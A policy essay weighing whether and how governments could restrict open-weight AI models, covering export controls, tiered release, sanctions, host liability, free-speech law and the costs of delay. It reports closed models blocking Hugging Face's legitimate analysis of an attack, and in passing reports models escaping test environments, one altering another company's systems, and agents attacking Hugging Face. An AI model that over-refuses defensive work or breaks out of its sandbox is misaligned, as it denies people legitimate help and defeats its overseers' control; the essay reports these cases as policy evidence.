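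All of these methods require developers to finish their tests before they publish the weights. Z.AI partly did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security companies examine the model first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. But Epoch's report on the Firefox attacks came out after the weights were public.

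## How a restriction on open weights would work

A government that considers a model too dangerous to publish needs legal power over the developer, who can keep the weights private until they are published. After that, a rule would have to cover everyone who has a copy, and nobody has a list of those people.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Fable was offline within a day of the order. The order worked because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the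 weights, it could still have closed its own service, but downloaded copies would have kept running.

A national rule also cannot be enforced abroad. A US law cannot make China's Moonshot submit its next Kimi model for testing, or punish it in Beijing for refusing. The US government can only control Moonshot's access to what it wants from the United States, such as chips, customers and space on American websites. This leaves a large gap, since Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

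| Tool | Whom it binds | When it acts | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or licence | Developers within the country's reach | Before publication | Foreign developers, and dangers the test misses |
| Tiered release | Developers and approved recipients | Before each widening of access | A single recipient can leak the weights |
| Export control on weights | Anyone who sends weights abroad | Before the transfer | Misuse at home, theft, weights already public |
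| Sanctions | People who deal with a foreign developer | Usually after it has published models | Existing copies |
| Liability for hosts | Websites and cloud companies | After publication | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Disclosure of use | Companies that use a model | After they adopt it | Anyone who hides the use or does not mind admitting it |

### A test or licence before release

The most direct tool is to require developers to test a model before publishing it and to let the regulator refuse permission. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill drew an intense backlash for including open models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

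The US government now reviews some models before release, but apparently not open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) criticises this omission in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that decision to exempt the new version from the same testing. Exempting open models also rewards developers for choosing the only form of release they cannot reverse.

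Some critics say testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards that the regulator approved. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning and stop it. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the regulator could base its decision on the model an attacker would have.

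Even a good test can miss dangers that appear only later. If only American developers had to wait for approval, some of their users would turn to Chinese models. A separate article in Just Security predicts that a complete halt to American open-weight development would have this effect.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of openness to the evidence of safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a leading model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Other people could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

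The tiers need thresholds, and developers have no common standard for setting them. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders had no shared test for comparing the two. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop such tests. They point to the "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and supports it with evidence and argument.

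A developer can never fully return a model to a more closed tier, and a leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, immediately moves it to the most open one. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is therefore safer than vetted downloads, but it costs more because someone has to run the computers and supervise the users. Unless a law requires tiers, a cautious developer that pays for this may lose users to a rival that publishes immediately.

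### Export controls

Export controls restrict who receives a model, usually by country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad using facilities built around American chips, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

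But the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company might have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a data centre in India, but not to post the same weights online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this gap. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the federal regulations. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

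Extending export licensing to open weights would be a drastic step, because a developer that posts a file on the open internet cannot control which countries it reaches and so would in effect need a licence to publish it at all. The developer could instead check the identity of everyone who downloads the file, but Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access. The controls would also do little to prevent misuse at home, and foreigners could still obtain the weights through thieves or intermediaries, as they have obtained restricted chips.

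Export law suits weights better than it suits hosted models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that export powers deal with discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model answers requests continuously. Sending someone a file of weights is a discrete transfer. But the government was able to enforce its June order because nobody had sent the file.

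China has direct power over most of the leading open-weight developers, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls of its own. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a model that met any of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that by 20 October.
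- It has at least two trillion parameters, which is another name for weights. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had reached this size, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or another such measure. Rankings often disagree, so this could cover many models.

A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The draft also does not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before it becomes final. Open releases might still be easy after that. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government would offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. In the Chinese state press, Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the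 commerce ministry as saying that companies could proceed once they had registered. Registration would help Beijing track releases, but would not by itself keep the next Kimi model private.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the computing power that developers need for training. The November regulation restricts the supply of advanced American chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It has been in force since the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation can hinder developers before a model exists, when there is nothing to copy. But it hinders harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and developers can still use Chinese chips or American ones they already have. WilmerHale also considers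 it unclear whether the Commerce Department has legal authority for the whole rule.

### Sanctions against foreign developers

The United States can also penalise a foreign developer by name. The Commerce Department's Entity List bars people from supplying a listed company with American goods, software or technology without a licence. It does not generally stop Americans from downloading what the company publishes. The department listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. The listing may have made the company's work slower or more expensive, but Z.AI has since published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

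Treasury sanctions can be broader, forbidding Americans to do any business with a company. They might force an American website to remove the company's models, though existing copies would remain. The emergency powers law behind most such sanctions prevents the president from blocking trade in "informational materials", and no court has decided whether weights qualify. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would avoid this problem by banning imports of Chinese AI models, including open ones.

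Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026 over distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had not acted on the threat. Even if imposed, sanctions for copying American models would be poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk, because a developer could avoid them by training a dangerous model without copying another one.

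### Liability for companies that host models

Once a model's weights are published, the easiest companies to regulate are those that distribute models or rent out the computers that run them. A government could forbid them to host a listed model or make them liable for the harm it causes. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also directs policymakers' attention to firms that provide access to models.

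MacCarthy argues that a ban on open weights could work because people would have to get the weights from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. This overstates the hosts' control, since people can also share files directly and run many models on their own computers.

A host's options depend on the service it provides. A website that distributes model files can only delete them. A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can refuse dangerous requests, much as the developer of a closed model can. A cloud company that only rents out machines usually knows little about what its customers do with them.

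A website can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but fine-tuned copies are harder to find and delete because their weights have changed. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face holds 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A host facing heavy liability might remove all the derivatives of a banned model, including harmless ones, because it earns little from any single free download. Congress could make this less likely by holding a host liable only if it kept a model after the regulator had listed it.

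MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep even though some people break them. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. That would probably reduce harms that depend on convenience, such as fake sexual images made by teenagers. It would do less to stop a group planning a biological attack, which needs only one copy and has a strong reason to look for it. MacCarthy acknowledges that hosts and users outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and proposes working with China to deal with them.

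### Disclosing the use of Chinese models

In November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Airbnb, for instance, uses Qwen in its customer service agent. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

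Such a rule would rely on embarrassment and would not prevent anyone from using a model. It might persuade a well-known company to switch supplier but would not affect a criminal, so it would clearly be a poor safeguard against attacks. It fits better with another worry in Washington, that American businesses will become dependent on Chinese AI.

Officials would also have to decide how much Chinese technology a system must use before the rule applies. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. If the rule covered only models that customers use directly, it would not apply to DoorDash's system. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it for bias or security faults.

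### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute wants the government to encourage American open releases. To cooperate against security threats and distillation, leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which can penalise competitors for coordinating. Under the institute's proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

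The bargain would bind only companies that accepted it, and would not stop others from publishing a dangerous model. It is meant to draw users away from Chinese models, partly for security. The institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, in which AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. A business that moved to a more resistant American model would be safer, but an attacker would have another model to choose from, so the effect on catastrophic risk would depend on how strict the evaluations were.

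A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. If a model failed shortly before its release date, the company would have to miss the date or substitute a weaker model. The institute concedes that releases must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives yet safe enough to publish, and that the range between the two may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese developers published models that an American evaluator would reject.

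### Whether weights are speech

American restrictions on publishing weights could also fail in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they publish. Whether this protection covers a file of weights is an open question.

The closest precedent is a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. According to the news outlet SAN (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list.

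In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the restrictions before those judges reached a decision. The case ended a few years later on a technicality. Bernstein had got most of what he wanted, but the case left no appellate ruling that later courts must follow.

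The withdrawn opinion was also narrow. The panel found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to exchange scientific ideas, but stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. It objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for decisions, and applicants could not promptly challenge a refusal in court.

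Other appeals courts did reach final decisions about code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Neither case involved anything like model weights.

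Those who see weights as protected speech can argue that researchers publish them to share results, and that others learn from studying them, as Cyberey and colleagues did in their bias audit. American courts also protect the right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, people could use that case to challenge a ban on downloading Chinese models.

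Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no reason to give the distribution of weights the automatic protection that research papers and readable source code get. A cryptographer can read a program and understand the idea behind it, but nobody can do that with a list of billions of numbers. Those numbers also come from an automated training process, and most people download them to make a computer do something.

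The argument against protecting weights as speech seems stronger for most downloads but weaker for research. A court could follow the DVD case and treat weights as speech while still allowing a restriction aimed at what they do. The government would then have to show that the danger was real and that the rule did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Tiered release would be easier to defend under that test than a complete ban, because researchers could still study the model.

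No court has settled whether weights are speech. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June sued over the order, but according to SAN it argued about the scope of export law and did not invoke the First Amendment. In March, a judge found that Anthropic would probably win a First Amendment claim against the Defense Department, but that case concerned retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude.

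In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even while the legal status of the weights is unclear. The panel's objections in Bernstein's case suggest that these protections could be published criteria, a short deadline for each decision and quick access to a judge. The June order would be a poor model because the Commerce Department imposed it by an unpublished letter.

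## Whether restrictions on open weights are justified

A government may have the legal power to keep a model's weights private without being justified in using that power. Whether such restrictions are justified became an urgent question in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on general tests and some officials reportedly considered stopping US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Within two weeks, more than 200 companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disagreed with part of the letter in a published statement.

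### Restricting the most capable models

People who want to restrict dangerous open-weight models point out that a developer can never take back published weights. They also argue that one attacker is enough to cause a disaster, even if almost everyone who downloads a model is harmless. Suppose a million people download a model that could help start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it that way. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10%. The developer of a closed model could try to stop that person. Defenders also need time to repair software or develop vaccines, and they lose that time if a dangerous ability reaches everyone at once.

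Amodei accepts much of this but opposes a general ban. In his statement on Anthropic's website, he writes that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones. But he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights.

He also explains why banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, regardless of what American companies download. His second fear is misuse by attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

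Amodei wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Only the tests directly affect whether a developer may publish weights. The body of the statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails, but tests that could never stop a release would achieve little. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government to take part.

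Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed models from competition. Anthropic sells access to those models and would benefit from limits on chips and distillation, which would slow its Chinese competitors. A large company can also afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one, though Amodei would exempt less capable models. But he rejects a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic's business most directly.

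Opponents of restrictions usually argue that law-abiding people would obey them and attackers would not. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that bad actors abroad would download them. This is a good objection to banning a model that is already public, but a much weaker objection to stopping an American developer from publishing one.

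### The industry letter

The companies' letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories when Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang shared it on 24 July (Fortune, 2026). Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which joined later, but not Anthropic.

The signatory companies concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen, customers can misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If the whole economy relies on a few closed models, they say, a fault in one can affect everybody. They also argue that open weights let many more people look for faults and build safeguards, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.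 They therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", along with public spending on computing power for start-ups and researchers.

Most of the signatories would lose money if governments restricted open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that other companies paid to train. DoorDash uses Chinese models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would otherwise have to buy from closed-model companies. OpenAI and Google have more mixed interests, because they sell closed models but also publish some smaller open ones. These interests make the number of signatures weak evidence for the arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

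Waiting for demonstrated harm before restricting open weights is reasonable when the risk is fake images or spam, but the first pandemic that a model helped to cause could kill millions. The letter also opposes a general ban on open weights, which is easier to argue against than a limit on a few dangerous models.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* objects on principle, arguing that regulators should pursue harmful conduct and leave code alone. The think tank cites the US government's retreat from restricting encryption in the 1990s as a precedent. It also asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted on a European server. These questions do make a ban based on nationality difficult. But punishing conduct deters only people who fear punishment, and it cannot undo a catastrophe.

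### The same review for open and closed models

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but argues that the industry campaign "overshot its mark" by also helping to exempt them from the government's safety review. He thinks any developer should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of its model, because ordinary use of both open and closed models can cause harm. He notes that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment much as closed models have done, although it did not break into anyone else's system.

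He would also ban any model that failed the review, whether open or closed. His position is close to Amodei's, differing mainly in how explicit each is about the consequences of failure.

Open and closed models can get different results from a review that holds them to the same standard. Suppose a model without safeguards could guide a novice through making a virus. The developer of a closed version might pass by showing that its filters and monitoring stop such requests. The developer of an open version would probably fail, because any user could delete the filters. Both versions are judged by how much harm people could do with the model in the form they receive, even if companies that publish weights might call the result unfair.

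MacCarthy adds that the United States would have more leverage in talks with China if it made passing the review a condition of access to the American market. The condition would be most effective against a company that earns a lot from American customers. Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own service and would lose that income, but it could still give the weights away.

### Competition and concentrated power

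If only a few companies offer advanced AI, they can raise prices, turn customers away and decide which subjects their models will discuss. Open weights limit this power because any company with enough computers can offer the same model. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The typical gap is smaller, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running an open model on one's own machines. A cheap model may also need more tokens, or more attempts, to finish the same job.

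The main argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published, but this also benefits honest users. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers in June could not have taken a downloaded model away from a hospital.

Open weights leave other kinds of concentration in place. People who run the largest models still need chips from Nvidia or computers from a cloud company. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so everyone else depends on a few companies to keep publishing weights, and those companies may stop. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the companies stopped publishing,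 hosts could still offer the existing models cheaply, but there might be no new ones to replace them.

Competition is therefore a strong argument against banning open weights altogether. It is a weaker argument against withholding a few of the most capable models, because most businesses could do most of their work with the rest. It still applies, though, because competition is weakest among the most capable models.

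### How much people use Chinese models

Much of the evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models' share of its traffic has nearly tripled since January 2026. Other figures come from scientific papers, which *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers, and from a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator that the Atlantic Council cites.

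| Figure | What it measures | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, August 2026 | American tokens on OpenRouter that went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | One service, and no data on privately run models | Uren |
| Close to 60%, mid-2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter that went to Chinese models, most of them open-weight | The same, and tokens are not the same as money or users | Rogin and Frankel |
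| 61%, 2026 | Chinese share of the open-weight models chosen in papers that used a single model family | Use is much heavier at Chinese institutions, and papers appear long after the work | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| Nearly half, July 2026 | Founders surveyed who used open-weight models in their products | One investor's network, and not all the models are Chinese | Atlantic Council |

The congressional investigators warn that OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run open weights privately. The figures could also overstate it. Developers use OpenRouter to switch between models, so they probably care more about price than most customers, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data. The figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare prices, but not that most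 American businesses rely on them.

### Dependence on Chinese models

The congressional report appeared on 20 November 2026, after the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, use Chinese models. The committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

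The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because people adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

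The comparison is only partly apt, because a phone company depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a business can run downloaded weights without ever contacting the developer. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. That answers the worry about data going to China, but not the worry that training has left a fault in the model. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was, a fault that would remain if the models ran on American servers.

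Uren finds the committees' account of these dangers "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have faults that ordinary tests miss. He is reassured by DoorDash, which told the committees that it treats all its models' output as untrusted. Other companies may be less careful. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to neglect security for a lower price.

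Companies may also find it easier to stop using Chinese models than the chairmen fear. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, so it has a substitute that most companies lack.

The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and establishing an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. A bar on sensitive uses makes sense where a hidden fault would do the most damage, even without proof that one exists. It would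 not hinder an attacker, who could still download the same model.

Concern about dependence on China is a poor reason to restrict American open models, because they are the most obvious alternative to Chinese ones. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, draws this conclusion and told Rogin and Frankel that the United States had to lead in open models. A government that fears both dependence and misuse faces a conflict over its country's most capable models, because publishing them would draw businesses away from Chinese suppliers but also make the models available to attackers.

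### Access for poorer countries

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions would harm countries that cannot train their own models. He cites research on public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that rent out computing power. It found them in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. People there can download a small open model, run it on an ordinary server and adapt it to their own language and laws. Without open models, many would have to send their data to a foreign company or go without AI.

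Gomes also predicts that restrictions would drive people to unofficial copies and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where fewer people can see what they do. His evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. People evade rules on chips and chatbots, so some would surely evade rules on weights, but neither example shows how many.

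Restricting only the most capable models would do less direct harm to the poorest countries, because those models are usually too large to run on an ordinary server. Richer countries without leading laboratories might lose more. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government support, builds on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model builds on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Poorer countries could still suffer later, since developers often train small models on the answers of large ones. The argument from access therefore supports setting a high capability threshold for any restriction.

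### Open models as tools for defence

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other companies. The Atlantic Council reports that those models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A filter may not be able to tell an investigator studying malicious code from an attacker.

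Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. But a small organisation may not think to apply until someone attacks it, so an open model is a valuable backup. The open model that Hugging Face used was not necessarily among the most capable models, since every open model at the time trailed the leading closed ones in hacking. A restriction on only the most capable models might therefore have left it available.

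The signatories of the July letter generalise from software, where defenders can run a model on their own code and send a fix to millions of machines. Amodei doubts that this applies in every field. He worries that a capable model might let someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence would take years at best. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, was a huge practical effort. He wants tests to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Tests can show what a model lets an attacker do, but they reveal less about how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond.

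The argument that open weights help defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biology. If filtering dangerous biology out of training data works on larger models, developers might eventually be able to publish a model that helps software defenders but is of little use to someone making a virus.

### What a delay would buy

Because leading open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, a restriction may only postpone the day when anyone can download a given ability. How long it postpones that day depends on who obeys:

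- If an American developer withholds a model as good as the best closed ones, attackers may have to wait four to seven months until a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent.
- If it withholds a model no better than existing open ones, the delay is close to zero.
- If Chinese developers also hold back, the delay lasts until their agreement breaks down, someone steals the weights or a developer elsewhere catches up.

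A delay reduces harm even if defenders do nothing, because attackers cannot use the model in the meantime. It reduces harm further if defenders use the time to repair weaknesses in their software. Suppose they repair a fixed share of the remaining weaknesses each month. The table uses invented repair rates to show the share still unrepaired when the open model is released.

| Repaired each month | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
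|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of those remaining | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| 10% of those remaining | 90% | 66% | 48% |
| 25% of those remaining | 75% | 32% | 13% |

If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, delaying a model's release by seven months would remove about half of attackers' targets, but at 2% a month the delay would make little difference. A government can therefore get more from the same delay by giving defenders early access to the best closed models and requiring them to install fixes promptly. In biology, a two-year programme to prepare a vaccine would be less than a third complete after seven months, so the population would still be unprotected when the model was released.

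The House committees claim that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By the committees' account, Anthropic's model was then five months old. A five-month lag is within the range that independent tests had already found, so it does not show that the lag has collapsed.

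In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans overstate how fast China is catching up, since evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For open weights, the answer depends on how long each defence takes to put in place. A five-month lead is ample if software makers need three months to find and repair the worst flaws, but far too short if hospitals need two years to replace old equipment.

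Delay also holds back researchers, start-ups and hospitals, which have to wait as long as attackers do. A rule that delayed every new model would keep them all permanently several months behind.

### When a restriction is justified

A restriction on publishing a model's weights is justified when the model is dangerous enough, attackers have no good substitute, and the government can reach the developer before publication.

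A model's weights should be restricted only if, without its safeguards, the model would substantially help people cause harm on a very large scale, faster than defenders could respond. There is fairly strong evidence, including Epoch AI's tests on Firefox, that open models can help with real hacking attacks. The House committees also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither case amounts to a catastrophe. If the reports are right, criminals are already using open models, though the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

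The evidence on biology is thinner. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus. The model answered rather than refusing, but that does not show that its instructions would work. The only randomised trial of laboratory work found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, though this result may not apply to later ones. The capability condition is unproven for biology and partly met for hacking. This uncertainty is a good reason to require tests now, because a short wait for the results does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

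Restricting a model's weights is justified only if attackers lack a good substitute. Most new open models fail this condition, because attackers can already download something nearly as good. An open model that matched the best closed models at hacking would meet it, because the developers of those closed models could notice and stop at least some of the attackers who might try to misuse them instead.

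**Enforceability.** For now, each government can enforce restrictions only on its own country's developers. The US government can stop Meta or OpenAI from publishing a model, if the courts allow it, but only the Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Z.AI. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can inspect published weights, so under an agreement between the two countries, neither would have to trust the other's word about its open models. That would be an advantage over most arms control agreements, but the governments would discover a violation only after the release, when it was too late to reverse.

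A ban on all open weights is not justified, because most open models are not dangerous enough and no single country can stop the dangerous ones. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not protect against attacks, though the risk of hidden faults can justify keeping those models out of sensitive government systems. The case for restriction is strongest for an American model that matches the leading closed models at hacking. Withholding it would probably give defenders several more months, which is long enough to be useful in software. Before refusing permission to release such a model, a government should have test results showing how much it would help an attacker, and a plan to finish software repairs before a Chinese equivalent arrives.

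## Formal methods for weighing the goals

Even when a model looks dangerous enough to restrict, a government has to weigh that danger against what would be lost by keeping the weights private, such as independent bias audits and competition. Economists and decision theorists have formal methods for such choices, but these can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Applying each method to one example makes it easier to see why.

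In this invented example, a regulator can let a developer publish a model's weights, approve a staged release to vetted users, or keep the model closed. The regulator does not know whether the model would give attackers a little extra help (small uplift) or a lot (large uplift). The table gives the net value of each outcome in arbitrary points.

| Option | If uplift is small | If uplift is large |
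|---|---|---|
| Open release | +10 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | +8 | −400 |
| Closed model | 0 | −50 |

The closed model still loses 50 points if uplift is large, because someone might steal the weights or get past the safeguards. Staged release keeps most of the benefits of openness, but any vetted user could leak the model.

### Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the chance that uplift is large:

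- open release is worth 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p
- staged release is worth 8(1 − p) − 400p, or 8 − 408p
- the closed model is worth −50p

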